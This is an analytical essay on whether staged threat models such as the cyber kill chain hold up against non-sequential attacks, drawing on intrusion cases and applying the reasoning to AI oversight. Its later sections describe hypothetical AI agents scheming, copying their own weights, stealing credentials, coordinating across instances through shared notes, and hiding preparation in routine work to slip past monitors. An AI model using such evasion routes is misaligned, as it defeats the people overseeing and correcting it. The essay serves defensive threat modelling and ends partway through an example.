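# Do staged threat models of AI misbehavior hold up against non-sequential strategies?

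## What a staged threat model promises the defender

A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, by which routes, and with what abilities and access. A staged threat model also assumes that every route follows the same fixed sequence of steps, which gives a defender several chances to notice an attack and stop it. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a 2011 paper by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defense contractor Lockheed Martin, sets out the best-known staged model, the "kill chain" of a computer intrusion. People who study AI risk often reason the same way, expecting a dangerous AI system to scout its surroundings, then gain whatever abilities or access it lacks, and only then do serious harm.

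An AI system might not follow these stages in order. It might skip a step, start from access that its operators gave it on the first day, or spread one step over hundreds of separate sessions. Non-sequential strategies like these could undermine a staged model, but probably not all of it at once. The model has several promised benefits for a defender, and a strategy that removes one can leave another intact. The defender therefore needs to know which benefits survive, and for which kinds of harm.

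### One intrusion, phase by phase

On March 3, 2009, someone emailed five users on Lockheed Martin's network about a conference of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, a professional society. The sender used the name of a real employee of the institute and attached a nomination form as a PDF. The company's incident response team found the attachment suspicious, analyzed it and worked out the rest of the attack.

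The sender had done some research, since the form was an exact copy of one on the institute's website and all five recipients had received similar malicious emails before. The sender hid a trivially encrypted backdoor installer in the PDF and mailed it from a Yahoo account. Opening the file would have set off code that used a flaw in Adobe's PDF software. Adobe had announced the flaw on February 19 and did not patch it until March 10. The code would have unpacked and run the installer while the reader looked at the harmless form. The installer would have put a backdoor in the Internet Explorer folder, under a file name that looked like an update, and the backdoor would have reported to an outside server through ordinary web requests. The attack failed before anyone could use the backdoor to look for what they wanted.

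Hutchins and colleagues divide every intrusion of this sort into seven phases. They also match defenses to each phase, sorting them by what the defense does to the intruder: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive or destroy. The table below gives their definitions and their entries in plainer words. (An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. A trojan is a hostile program disguised as a harmless one.)

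| Phase | What the intruder does | Ways to detect it | Ways to stop or hamper it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets, for example from conference proceedings and mailing lists | Analysis of website visits | Firewall rules |
| Weaponization | Joins a remote access trojan to an exploit in a deliverable file | Network intrusion detection | Network intrusion prevention |
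| Delivery | Sends the file, usually by email attachment, website or USB stick | Vigilant users | Proxy filters, antivirus scanning in transit, queuing |
| Exploitation | Triggers the code on the victim's machine, through a software flaw or by fooling the user | Intrusion detection on the machine | Patching, blocking code from running in data memory |
| Installation | Installs the trojan or a backdoor in order to stay | Intrusion detection on the machine | Confining programs to one part of the file system, antivirus |
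| Command and control | Opens a channel to an outside server and works the machine by hand | Network intrusion detection | Firewall rules, intrusion prevention, slowing or redirecting the connection |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, alters or destroys data, or moves on to other machines | Audit logs | Throttling traffic, decoy systems |

In the last row, which covers an intruder who is already copying files, Hutchins and colleagues list only a log, a throttle and a decoy, and they leave "deny" and "disrupt" blank. This partly explains why they care so much about catching intruders early.

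### Where the chain comes from

The phrase "kill chain" comes from air force targeting. In October 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, the US Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that the service would soon be able to locate and target anything moving on the planet. *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000) recounts how his remark became an unofficial slogan and grew into the six steps of that title. A crew finds a possible target, fixes its exact position, tracks it as it moves, picks a weapon, engages it, and assesses what the strike did.

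*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives an example from Baghdad on April 7, 2003. Someone reported seeing Saddam Hussein in a neighborhood there at about 2 p.m. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber changed course to strike, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater at the spot.

Hutchins and colleagues adapted the military kill chain for network defenders. An air force tries to get through the steps faster, while a network defender tries to stop an attacker at one of them. The military version could already be interrupted this way. *Compressing the Kill Chain*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, notes that Serb tank crews hid under trees during the 1999 NATO air campaign, since a tank has to be found before it can be bombed. Hutchins and colleagues likewise call the process a chain because a failure at any one link interrupts the whole process.

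### Four promises

From this picture Hutchins and colleagues draw four promises to the defender.

1. The attacker must pass every phase. An adversary "must progress successfully through each stage of the chain" before reaching the objective.
2. One block stops the whole attack: "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary."
3. A sign of a late phase shows that the earlier phases succeeded. An analyst who finds a backdoor calling home can assume that somebody delivered it, triggered it and installed it, and can go back for the evidence.
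4. Detection can move earlier over time. Every attempt teaches the defender something about the attacker's tools, and that knowledge helps the defender catch the next attempt at an earlier phase.

These rest on different grounds. That one block is enough follows by plain logic from the need to pass every phase: if success takes all seven, failing at any of them means failing. Reading backward from a late sign takes a stronger assumption. Each phase has to depend on the ones before it, and it is not enough that the final theft depends on all of them. (A cake needs both flour and eggs, but eggs in the fridge do not show that anyone has bought flour.)

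Moving detection earlier relies on attackers repeating themselves. Hutchins and colleagues argue that attackers must reuse tools and infrastructure to keep their costs down, so a returning attacker will use something the defender has already seen. This approach works only if defenders update faster than attackers change. Defenders learn very little from an attacker who strikes once or builds everything afresh each time.

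Even when a single block works as promised, it ends only one attempt. Whoever sent the email of March 3, 2009, sent another the next day.

### Three attempts, twice over

To show how the promises work together, Hutchins and colleagues sketch three attempts by one attacker over seven months. In December the defenders detect the weaponization and block the delivery. While studying the blocked file, they find a "zero-day", an exploit for a flaw that no defender knew about. In March the attacker sends the same exploit in different packaging and by a different route, so the defenses that worked in December miss it. Another block still stops the attack, presumably one the defenders built after studying the exploit. By June they have detections and blocks at every phase from weaponization to command and control.

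All three attempts fail, so counting successful break-ins would give zero each time. Comparing the attempts phase by phase shows that the defenders were relying on much less in March than in December. They would have had no protection in March if they had thrown the December email away without asking what it would have done next. Hutchins and colleagues call this step synthesis. The analyst works out the phases that never happened, in case a later attempt gets past the block that worked this time.

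This example is only an illustration. The evidence comes from three emails sent in March 2009. The one on March 4 had a new subject (a missile defense conference), new recipients and a new IP address, but it came from the same Yahoo account and contained the same exploit and backdoor. The defenders recognized these features and blocked it. The email of March 23 looked unrelated. Its subject was "Celebrities Without Makeup", its sender was new, and its PowerPoint attachment used a zero-day that Microsoft would not acknowledge for another ten days. But the attacker had reused the IP address from March 4, the encryption method and the backdoor, which exposed the attack despite the zero-day.

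This supports the claim that detection can move earlier, because the defenders stopped an exploit they had never seen by recognizing other parts of the attack that they had seen before. But the sample is small, and the defenders chose it and included only attacks that failed. It also excludes attackers who changed everything, because nobody would have linked their emails to the campaign.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) applies the seven phases to a defense that failed, the theft of 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target. The committee's majority staff compiled the analysis from press reports and outside analyses. The thieves first emailed malware to Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor with remote access to Target's network for billing, and stole its login. They entered Target's network on November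 12, 2013, and by November 30 they had malware on most of the cash registers and were installing more to carry the data out. Target's detection software raised an urgent alert at each of those later installations. The security staff did not react, and they had not allowed the software to delete the malware automatically. The thieves began moving data out on December 2, and Target learned of the breach ten days later from the Department of Justice.

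The Senate staff name something that Target or Fazio could have done at each phase. That fits the idea that an intruder passes many places where one good block would have stopped the attack. But Target had plenty of alarms, and an alarm doesn't stop an intruder by itself. The phases also fit the facts a little loosely. The staff put both the email to Fazio and the later upload of malware to Target's registers under "delivery", although these were attacks on two different companies.

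### The same reasoning applied to AI

The AI version of the chain has fewer stages, and there is no agreed list of them. Roughly, in the reconnaissance stage, a model learns where it is running and who is watching. In the middle stages it acquires abilities, credentials, money or computing power, and in the last it carries out the harmful act. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), for instance, describes a three-stage route in which a model learns about its surroundings through ordinary work, carries out a series of actions that are individually too innocent to set off an alarm, and then reaches the systems meant to contain it.

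The model doesn't have to break in at the start of that route, because it is already inside, doing its job. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) reflect this difference in two separate threat models. One describes an agent that escapes the environment it started in and gathers resources on its own. This looks much like an intrusion, since the agent has to open outside connections and obtain computing power. The other describes an agent that an institution has properly deployed and that goes beyond what its operators intended. This second agent needs no ability that current systems lack, so a defender may wait a long time for it to acquire something. Bollinger and colleagues rank it as the more urgent threat for anyone investing in detection.

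Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, whether or not malice is involved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Scheming is a narrower and more worrying kind of misalignment, in which a system pursues misaligned aims covertly and, unlike the coin agent, hides its aims or abilities from the people overseeing it.

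A monitor is a person or program that watches a model's reasoning or actions for signs of misbehavior. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), places monitoring between auditing a model before release and investigating incidents afterward. Monitors can be imprecise. UK AISI built one to catch models cheating on its tests, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and checked it against examples of cheating that people had found by hand. The institute still treats the resulting counts as a minimum, since the monitor may have missed some cases.

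A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear and aviation engineers wrote them long before AI developers did. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to write code on its internal servers but worries that it might copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to a computer outside the company. A short safety case might run as follows. To copy its weights out, the agent would have to find them, obtain a credential for the storage, and send a very large file out through the network. In testing, it never obtained the credential. A monitor reads every command the agent runs and has flagged no attempt to get one. If a later version starts trying, the monitor will flag that well before any file moves, and the company will tighten its controls.

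The passage contains all four of the kill chain's promises. The agent must complete every step, and failing to get the credential is enough to stop it. The last sentence relies on early warning that improves with experience. The quiet monitor is meant to show that nothing worse has happened. This follows from the promise about late signs, because if a late step proves that the early steps took place, then the absence of the early steps proves that the late one did not.

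The logic of that reversal is valid, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. A quiet monitor shows only that nobody saw an early step, and one may still have happened. Hutchins and colleagues don't need to assume that no early step happened. They treat it as normal for a defender to catch an intruder late, after missing every earlier step, and they use the late detection as a reason to go back and look for those steps. The company in the example has no late detection to give it a reason to look.

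In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) apply "indications and warning", a method used by intelligence agencies, to give early warning of loss of control, a state in which operators can no longer prevent or reverse what an AI system does. They list seven indicators, including scheming, deception and unauthorized acquisition of resources, and define warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1 the behaviors appear only in research settings, at level 3 they recur across real deployments, and at level 5 the means of control have failed. They expect loss of control to emerge gradually and want organizations to decide how they will respond before control is lost.

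The scale's lower levels record where and how often people have observed a behavior, not steps a system must take before it can do worse. The scale therefore does not rule out a jump from level 1 to level 5, and its value as a warning depends on whether the expectation of gradual change is correct.

Other accounts of loss of control drop the sequence almost entirely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three factors that would all have to be present: abilities sufficient to undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. However, it also expects a system to combine several abilities "in sequence" over long periods. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) borrows a similar set of three factors from criminology, in which harm arises when a system has a misaligned motive and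 a harmful capability, and evades monitoring.

On accounts like these, harm needs all three factors, so a defender who reliably removes any one of them prevents it, whatever order they arrive in. Inferring earlier stages from a later one works less well, because the factors have no fixed order. A developer who discovers that a model can break into servers has not learned whether the model has any motive to do so, and has no reason to think that a motive, if it comes, will be visible before the model acts on it.

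## The security debate over fixed sequences

The kill chain was appealing partly because it gave defenders reason for optimism. According to The CyberWire, a security news outlet, the common view before 2011 was that defenders had to be right every time because an attacker needed to be lucky only once. The Lockheed Martin paper argued instead that an attacker had to succeed at every stage, so a defender could stop the attack by blocking just one.

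Critics soon called this too optimistic. They said that defenders cannot see the first phases, that the model encourages them to guard the edge of the network and hunt for malware, that it ignores employees who already have access, and that real attackers skip and repeat steps. Some of these objections are much more serious than others.

### Before the break-in and after it

Giora Engel, a security entrepreneur, made the best-known early attack on the model. In *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain* (2014), he argued that reconnaissance, weaponization and delivery happen out of view, where security staff cannot directly address or influence them. He is plainly right about weaponization, since the attacker builds the hostile file on their own machine. *Multi-Stage Attack Detection via Kill Chain State Machines* (2021), which turns the chain into a formal model for detection software, similarly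 argues that defenders usually can't detect steps that happen outside the target organization, or can do so only with massive effort.

Defenders can see delivery as it happens, because an email has to arrive somewhere. Lockheed Martin's defenders caught the March 2009 emails on arrival and learned about the weaponization afterward by taking the files apart. So two phases are hidden from the defender in real time, rather than the three in Engel's objection. That still weakens the promise of early warning. Analyzing visits to the company website can reveal some reconnaissance, as Hutchins and colleagues suggest, but an attacker who reads conference proceedings never has to visit the website.

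Engel's complaint about time is stronger, because it concerns the part of an attack that defenders can see.

 

By his account, the first six phases take relatively little time, while the seventh can last months and involve thousands of small steps, all of which the model puts in a single row. The thieves who robbed Target spent almost three weeks inside its network before any card data left, and the seven phases have no separate place for their movement from a contractor's billing login to the cash registers.

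Engel concluded that the chain reinforces "old-school, perimeter-focused, malware-prevention thinking". He advised defenders to assume instead that a determined attacker will get in, and to watch for small changes in how users and computers behave. He had a commercial interest in this advice, since he founded LightCyber, which worked on this kind of behavioral analysis, but the advice may still be good.

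A supporter of the model can reply that it doesn't require a company to spend its whole budget on the first six phases. But a team that measures itself by how early it detects attacks has little reason to divide the last phase more finely. Engel tells anyone who must use the chain to "zero in on No. 7", the last phase.

The complaint that the kill chain focuses on malware is easier to check against the definitions. Four of the seven phases, from weaponization to installation, follow one hostile file. An attacker who logs in remotely with a stolen password needs none of them. *Identification of Attack Paths Using Kill Chain and Attack Graphs* (Sadlek, Čeleda and Tovarňák, 2022) repeats this criticism and adds that the chain gives insufficient support for phishing. The second criticism is surprising, because the model's main evidence was three phishing emails. It probably means that the model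 mentions deceiving a person only under exploitation and doesn't treat it as a separate phase.

### An employee and a trusted update

Insiders pose a more basic problem because they already have the access an outside attacker is trying to gain. *Using An Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model To Increase Attack Resiliency* (Malone, 2016) quotes Patrick Reidy of the FBI, who called the kill chain excellent for external attacks but said it "doesn't exactly work for insider threats."

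Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence agent, first sold secrets to Soviet military intelligence in 1979. He stopped, began again in 1985, stopped in 1991 and began again in 1999. He took material he could access through his job and left it for his handlers at hiding places in parks. In the late 1990s he also searched the bureau's electronic case files for his own name to see whether he was under investigation. The FBI arrested him in February 2001, after buying a file about the then unidentified spy from a Russian source.

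The usual reply is that Hutchins and colleagues were modeling well-resourced outsiders, not treacherous employees. That's fair, but it limits how far defenders can rely on the chain. They don't know in advance which kind of attacker to expect, so finding no sign of a break-in doesn't rule out theft by an insider.

Supply-chain attacks pose a different problem. By September 2019, attackers had entered the systems of SolarWinds, a Texas software company. The US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. They hid a backdoor in Orion, SolarWinds' network-monitoring program, and from March 2020 the company unknowingly sent it to up to 18,000 customers in signed, routine updates.

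The backdoor lay dormant for up to two weeks, then sent the name of the victim's network to an outside server. The attackers used these reports to choose which victims to pursue, then compromised about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The security company FireEye discovered the campaign in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own tools.

The table sets both cases against the seven phases, as the victim would have experienced them.

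| Phase | Hanssen, from the FBI's side | SolarWinds, from a customer's side |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Merged with his ordinary work | Mostly invisible, and partly later than installation |
| Weaponization | Absent | Invisible, since it happened inside SolarWinds |
| Delivery | Absent | Visible, but as a routine signed update |
| Exploitation | Absent, since his own login was enough | Merged with installation |
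| Installation | Absent | Visible, but the customer did it willingly |
| Command and control | Absent from the network | Visible in principle, but disguised as Orion's own traffic |
| Actions on objectives | Present, in three periods over 22 years | Present for a small minority of those who installed the update |

Hanssen's case lacked most of the points at which a defender could have blocked him. He also reversed the expected order by searching for his own name almost two decades after he first sold secrets. The SolarWinds attack included nearly all the phases, but several took place at SolarWinds rather than at its customers. An analyst can draw a complete kill chain for the intrusion into SolarWinds, which would have helped that company but would not have warned a customer who saw only an update from a trusted supplier.

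The claim that blocking one step is enough to stop an attack held up better. A firewall that kept Orion servers from contacting the internet would have made the backdoor useless, as US officials later acknowledged. The customer could have set that rule without knowing about the earlier steps.

### Goals and techniques without a required order

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, developed ATT&CK, the most widely used alternative. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) traces it to a research program that began in 2010 on a live part of MITRE's own network. One team imitated known attackers and another tried to detect them, both assuming the attacker had already got in. They needed a shared list of what attackers do. MITRE produced the first version in September 2013 and released it publicly in May 2015, with 96 techniques under nine tactics.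 By April 2018 the version for company networks had 219 techniques.

A tactic in ATT&CK is a short-term goal, such as staying in a system or stealing credentials, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Strom and colleagues treat tactics as tags, and one technique can have several. For example, an attacker might use Rundll32, a standard Windows program, to run hostile code or to avoid detection while running it. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, tactics are unordered and may not all occur in one intrusion, because an attacker's goals change during the intrusion.

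This deals with several of the complaints. An analyst can record what Hanssen did without leaving five phases blank, and can describe months of activity inside a network in far more detail than the phrase "actions on objectives" allows. Strom and colleagues think high-level models like the kill chain help explain an attacker's broad goals but are ineffective at showing how actions relate to each other or which records would reveal them.

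ATT&CK kept some order between steps. Its first version treated collecting data as part of exfiltration, which means removing the data. MITRE later separated the two, partly because an attacker may gather files at one time and remove them at another, and defenders can detect each activity in a different place. The 2018 design also lists the permissions an attacker needs for a technique. If a technique requires administrator rights, the attacker must already have them, either from an earlier step or through their job.

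ATT&CK lost the account of how a particular attack unfolded. Its record of a campaign lists the techniques the attackers used, but generally not their order or which depended on which. Ferraz, Sonaglio and colleagues (2025), in *The Procedural Semantics Gap in ATT&CK-in-STIX*, examined these records in their machine-readable form and pointed out that several different attacks could fit the same record. When they tried to re-create two campaigns, ShadowRay and Soft Cell, in a test environment, they could do so reliably only after reconstructing the missing information and checking it.

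Losing the order matters to defenders as well as to people imitating attackers. When an analyst finds one sign of an attack, an unordered list of goals offers less guidance about where to look next. It can also encourage a team to count how many techniques it can detect, even though the team could detect most of them and still leave one complete route of attack unmonitored.

### Putting loops into the chain

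In his 2017 master's thesis at Leiden University, *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*, Paul Pols tried to restore some of the sequence without returning to a single fixed order. He combined the Lockheed Martin model with ATT&CK into a "Unified Kill Chain" of 18 phases, which he developed in collaboration with Fox-IT, a Dutch security company.

The phases fall into three broad groups, in which the attacker gains a foothold, spreads through the network, and then acts on the objective. The first group includes a separate phase for social engineering, the manipulation of people. The second includes exploring the network, gaining higher privileges, stealing credentials, and moving to other machines. An attacker may repeat these steps on every new machine, in whatever order suits the situation. The phases are therefore only partially ordered. An outsider needs a foothold before spreading from it,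 but may steal credentials before or after exploring the network.

Pols tested the model on simulated attacks by Fox-IT's own staff and on the operations of Fancy Bear, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. He found that attackers could bypass phases, repeat them, or go through them out of order. An attacker who bypasses a phase also bypasses the defenses attached to it. He therefore advised defenders to concentrate on the phases that attackers need or go through often, even if these come late. The original model instead emphasizes stopping an attack as early as possible.

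This is sensible advice, though the case studies cover few attackers. Also, if any of the model's 18 phases may be missing and many may repeat, it will fit almost any intrusion, so an analyst learns less from finding that it fits.

Later work has at least shown that people can use the Unified Kill Chain. Hönö (2023), in *From Moonlight Maze to Solarwinds*, applied it to public reports on Fancy Bear and two other groups connected to Russia, APT29 and Turla. All three generally began by sending malicious emails or luring victims to a compromised website, and they operated in mostly similar ways. They could also change their methods when needed. A defender would do well to prepare for the common openings, but a group's past habits are weak evidence about what it will do once its usual methods stop working.

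*Multi-Stage Attack Detection via Kill Chain State Machines* adds a reason why attacks might follow a sequence. Security-sensitive organizations commonly divide their networks into zones, and an attacker who wants something in an inner zone has to cross the outer ones first. On this view, part of the sequence comes from how defenders build the network. Adding barriers can make attacks more sequential, while giving one account access to everything lets an attacker who controls it skip steps.

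### How regular are real intrusions?

A large set of intrusions with a recorded time for every step would make this debate easier to settle. The available studies mostly rely on published reports, and each measures something slightly different.

Rahman, Wroblewski and colleagues (2024), in *Mining Temporal Attack Patterns from Cyberthreat Intelligence Reports*, come closest to measuring the order of attack steps. They built software that identifies the ATT&CK techniques in a report and classifies how each pair relates in time. One technique may come before another, the two may overlap because one needs the other, or they may happen independently during the same part of the attack. Across 713 reports they found 124 recurring patterns in nine categories. The most common category was tricking a user into running malicious code to begin the attack, followed by getting past anti-malware software.

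So some steps do recur in a regular order, but these patterns link pairs of techniques and don't establish that a full seven-step sequence is regular. Some pairs could hardly occur in reverse, since a victim cannot open an attachment that nobody has sent. The selection of reports also favors order. Rahman and colleagues used 94 reports to train and test the software, and they excluded any that did not describe an attack step by step in chronological order. Intrusions that returned to earlier steps, or that investigators could not reconstruct, were therefore less likely to be included.

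Attackers seem to reuse the same techniques. *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (2024) analyzes 667 reports documenting 10,370 uses of techniques, or about 16 per report. Of the 594 techniques in the catalogue, 19 account for 37.3% of these uses. The study also identifies 425 pairs of techniques that appear together more often than chance would explain. This supports the idea that defenders can learn from past attacks, but two techniques can appear together in many reports without always appearing in the same order.

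Ferraz and colleagues reached a more negative result. Only 43.0% of ATT&CK's techniques appeared in any recorded campaign. They also looked for the longest series of techniques that different campaigns shared in the same order, allowing for gaps, and found no reusable procedure. This doesn't prove that attackers follow no common sequence, because the records contained no times. Ferraz and colleagues instead arranged each campaign's techniques by the standard order of ATT&CK's tactics, from reconnaissance to impact, and they say the result is not a record of how the attack ran. Their finding shows that the public data contain little information about order.

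These studies also have a selection bias that none of them can remove. Strom and colleagues note that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public, and undiscovered intrusions cannot be reported at all. If defenders look for attacks that follow the chain, they will tend to find and publish those attacks.

Newer tools face the same shortage of data. *ChainWatch* (2026), a design for detecting attacks on AI agents, assumes that attacks are more likely to move forward through the stages than backward, and unlikely to jump more than two stages at once. Its designers chose the probabilities themselves and have not yet estimated them from labeled attacks.

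### The case for keeping phases

Many practitioners never took the chain as literally as its critics did. For *Cybersecurity in practice*, Muller (2024) observed security organizations in Norway, the United States and Britain between 2018 and 2020, and interviewed people in several other countries. The head of one European emergency response team told her that the chain is "a way of thinking" as well as a model. She also quotes Ben Buchanan and his coauthors, who in 2020 called it "a checklist of tasks that attackers work through".

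An analyst can use a checklist like this without assuming that the attacker followed it in order. After finding a suspicious outside connection, the analyst asks what delivered the software, what else it installed, and what it was there to take. The answer to any of these questions can be "nothing." Most of the objections about skipped and repeated steps don't apply to this use of the chain, because the analyst is using it to guide an investigation, not to predict the attacker's next move.

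The chain can still mislead. Muller, who is critical of it, argues that its ready-made categories shape what analysts recognize as a threat. An investigator whose categories include malware delivery but not disloyal colleagues may be slow to suspect one.

Eric Hutchins, the lead author of the original paper, has since revised the idea himself. He was working at Meta when he and a colleague published a new version. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, wanted one framework for hacking, fraud, election interference, human trafficking and other abuses, since real operations often mix them. Their "Online Operations Kill Chain" has ten links:

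1. Acquiring assets, such as email addresses and social media accounts
2. Disguising them
3. Gathering information
4. Coordinating and planning
5. Testing a platform's defenses
6. Evading detection
7. Indiscriminate engagement, such as posting to nobody in particular
8. Targeted engagement
9. Compromising assets, such as taking over someone's account
10. Enabling longevity, so that the operation survives attempts to remove it

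Reconnaissance, the first phase in 2011, is now third. Nimmo and Hutchins reason that anyone who scouts a target on social media has probably had to obtain an account and disguise it first. The new order also partly addresses the complaint about invisible early phases. A company under attack may not see the attacker setting up accounts, but the platform that hosts them might. Nimmo and Hutchins therefore want investigators in different organizations to pool what they see. That would help with an operation spread across many services if the organization with the early evidence recognizes it and is willing and legally able to share it.

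The larger change is that they call the links "modular". Not every operator goes through every phase, and an analyst records only the links that are present. In their example, an imagined influence campaign registers accounts through an unusual email provider, gives them computer-generated profile pictures, and then posts links to state media. Investigators who notice the combination of provider and picture could catch further accounts before they post anything. The method requires the operators to repeat a recognizable combination, but it works even if they skip half of the ten links.

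### Where the two sides now agree

Few people on either side still claim that every attacker must pass through every phase. Microsoft accepts in its guide to the kill chain that attackers "don't always follow every stage". AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics professionals, says the model fits advanced attackers fairly well but misses the "fluid movement between steps" that follows a break-in. SecurityWeek's *Meta Develops New Kill Chain Thesis* argues that no single chain can reflect all attacks because there are so many kinds of attackers and targets.

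Critics of fixed sequences have also made concessions. MITRE calls ATT&CK and the kill chain complementary, with the chain describing an attack at a higher level, and Pols kept phases even after finding that attackers bypass them. Both sides accept that defenders have to look for intruders who are already inside, and that a shared list of phases helps people compare attacks.

Nimmo and Hutchins are less clear about how much one block achieves. According to the 2011 paper, one was enough. In their summary, Nimmo and Hutchins say only that breaking one link can disrupt "at least part of the operation", and that stopping it completely may take many breaks. Yet later in the same paper they write that disrupting one tactic can disrupt an entire operation. Each statement can be true of different operations. If every version of an attack needs the same stolen credential, protecting that credential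 is enough. If the attackers have other ways in, or don't need to break in, the defender has closed one route and still has to find the others.

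## Three meanings of stage order, and the strategies that break each

People who argue about whether attacks happen in stages often mean different things by it. They may mean that one step makes another possible, that it comes earlier, or that the defender will see it in time to prevent what follows. These claims need separate names:

- Prerequisite order means that step B cannot succeed unless someone has achieved step A.
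- Time order means that step A happens before step B.
- Visibility order means that signs of step A reach the defender before step B does its harm.

When a burglar forces a window, sets off the alarm and then looks for the jewelry, all three kinds of stage order hold. If the thief is instead a cleaner with a key from the owner, entry is still a prerequisite for taking the jewelry and still comes first, but visibility order fails because the owner sees nothing unusual until the jewelry is gone. Visibility order can also fail in a real break-in, for instance if a camera records it on Friday and nobody watches the recording until Monday.

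One stage can regularly come before another without being a prerequisite for it. A burglar may walk past every house the day before robbing it, but could rob it just as easily without doing so. Many of the recurring pairs of techniques that Rahman and colleagues found in intrusion reports could be such habits.

Even a step that is unnecessary and comes late can give a useful warning. Suppose a clerk schedules a fraudulent payment for Friday, then deletes some records on Wednesday to hide it. An auditor notices the deletion on Thursday and cancels the payment. The deletion came after the clerk had set up the fraud, and the payment didn't depend on it, but the auditor still saw it before any money moved.

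Prerequisite order does constrain timing a little. If B needs A, A has to be in place by the time B succeeds. But A could have been in place for years, and someone with no part in the attack could have put it there. Two prerequisites of the same goal also don't have to come in a particular order. A thief who wants to read an encrypted file needs the file and the key, and can steal either one first.

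A defender relies on prerequisite order to block an attack and on visibility order to get early warning. Time order alone supports only a guess about what the attacker will do next. The company in the earlier safety case was right about a prerequisite, since the agent needed a credential to copy its own weights. But the company also felt safe because the monitor raised no alerts, which assumed that the monitor would detect the earlier stages of an attack.

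### What each strategy breaks

The table below sorts five non-sequential strategies by their effect on each kind of order.

| Strategy | Prerequisite order | Time order | Visibility order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a step that someone else has supplied | Holds | Holds, though the step may be much older than the attack | Fails, because there is no attempt to notice |
| Doing steps in parallel | Holds | Fails between the parallel steps | Weakens, because the signs arrive close together |
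| Spreading steps over many instances or model generations | Holds for the group, but not for each member | Can hold across the group | Fails if the defender watches each member separately |
| Merging preparation with ordinary work | Holds | Holds | Fails, because the signs look innocent |
| Letting harm accumulate with no decisive act | Has no final step to apply to | Has no clear before and after | Fails unless someone tracks the total |

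Every strategy in the table disrupts visibility order, but the first four leave prerequisite order intact. Blocking a stage is therefore a more reliable defense than relying on early warning, at least against these strategies.

When someone else supplies a step, an AI agent can use it without doing anything suspicious. If a developer gives the agent permission to release software on its first day, the agent never has to seek that permission, and the company's record of the grant looks like ordinary setup. The company can still revoke the permission, which would work as well as if the agent had stolen it. A supplied step differs from one that was never necessary. An attacker who guesses a password on the first try has skipped reconnaissance, so a threat model that listed reconnaissance as a prerequisite was wrong.

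Parallel steps mainly reduce the defender's warning time. Suppose an attack needs three tasks of one week each, and the defender notices each task when it is finished. If the attacker does them one after another, the defender has two weeks between the first sign and the completion of the last task, but if three people do them at once, the defender has no warning.

Spreading the steps across instances or model generations causes trouble because whoever takes a step need not be the one who met its prerequisites. One instance of a model might learn how a system works and leave a note in a shared file, and another might act on the note. The second instance's log would then contain no reconnaissance. If the steps were spread across model generations, the gap between them could be longer, and the developer might have retired the earlier model before the later one did anything harmful. A defender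 who compares the logs might still see the whole sequence.

An agent that prepares for an attack while doing ordinary work leaves plenty of signs, but they don't distinguish an attack from legitimate work. An agent asked to fix a faulty release process has to read about that process, and the same reading would help it misuse the process later. The problem is older than AI agents. In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing model an intruder with four kinds of attack step. One is a remote login between machines that trust each other, which they note is usually a legitimate action by a regular user.

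Accumulating harm is the most awkward case for any staged model. Engineer Nancy Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* uses the example of the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. Under pressure to cut costs, managers had eliminated refrigeration, put off maintenance and reduced the workforce. These choices slowly brought the plant to a point where any slight error could cause a major accident, though nobody had decided to make it dangerous. The immediate trigger was a slip disk left out during pipe washing. Leveson argues that something else would have set off an accident if that hadn't. Nobody can test this, but a similar, much milder leak the year before makes it plausible.

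### From one route to several

A chain has only one route to the harm, so every step is a cut point, meaning a step that lies on every route to the harm. This is why Hutchins and colleagues could claim that one block would stop an attack. The claim fails if another route avoids the blocked step.

Attack trees make the other ways explicit. In *Attack Trees*, Bruce Schneier (1999) puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath. To open a safe, for example, an attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for someone to install it badly. Any one of these is enough, so the goal is an OR node. An AND node requires everything beneath it. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the attacker must listen to a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination during it. An AND node expresses prerequisites without specifying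 their order in time.

Schneier also puts prices on the branches. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. In his invented figures, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, which Schneier presumes is the price of hiring thugs to make threats. Making the bribe $60,000 more expensive therefore adds only $40,000 to the cost of the cheapest attack, because the attacker can take another route.

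### One harm, three routes

An attack graph extends the same idea by letting routes split and rejoin. Suppose a company worries that its AI coding agent will put a harmful change into the payment system. A small graph of the problem might have seven nodes:

- A: The agent has a working account.
- B: The agent knows how the company releases software.
- C: The agent holds a reviewer's stolen credential.
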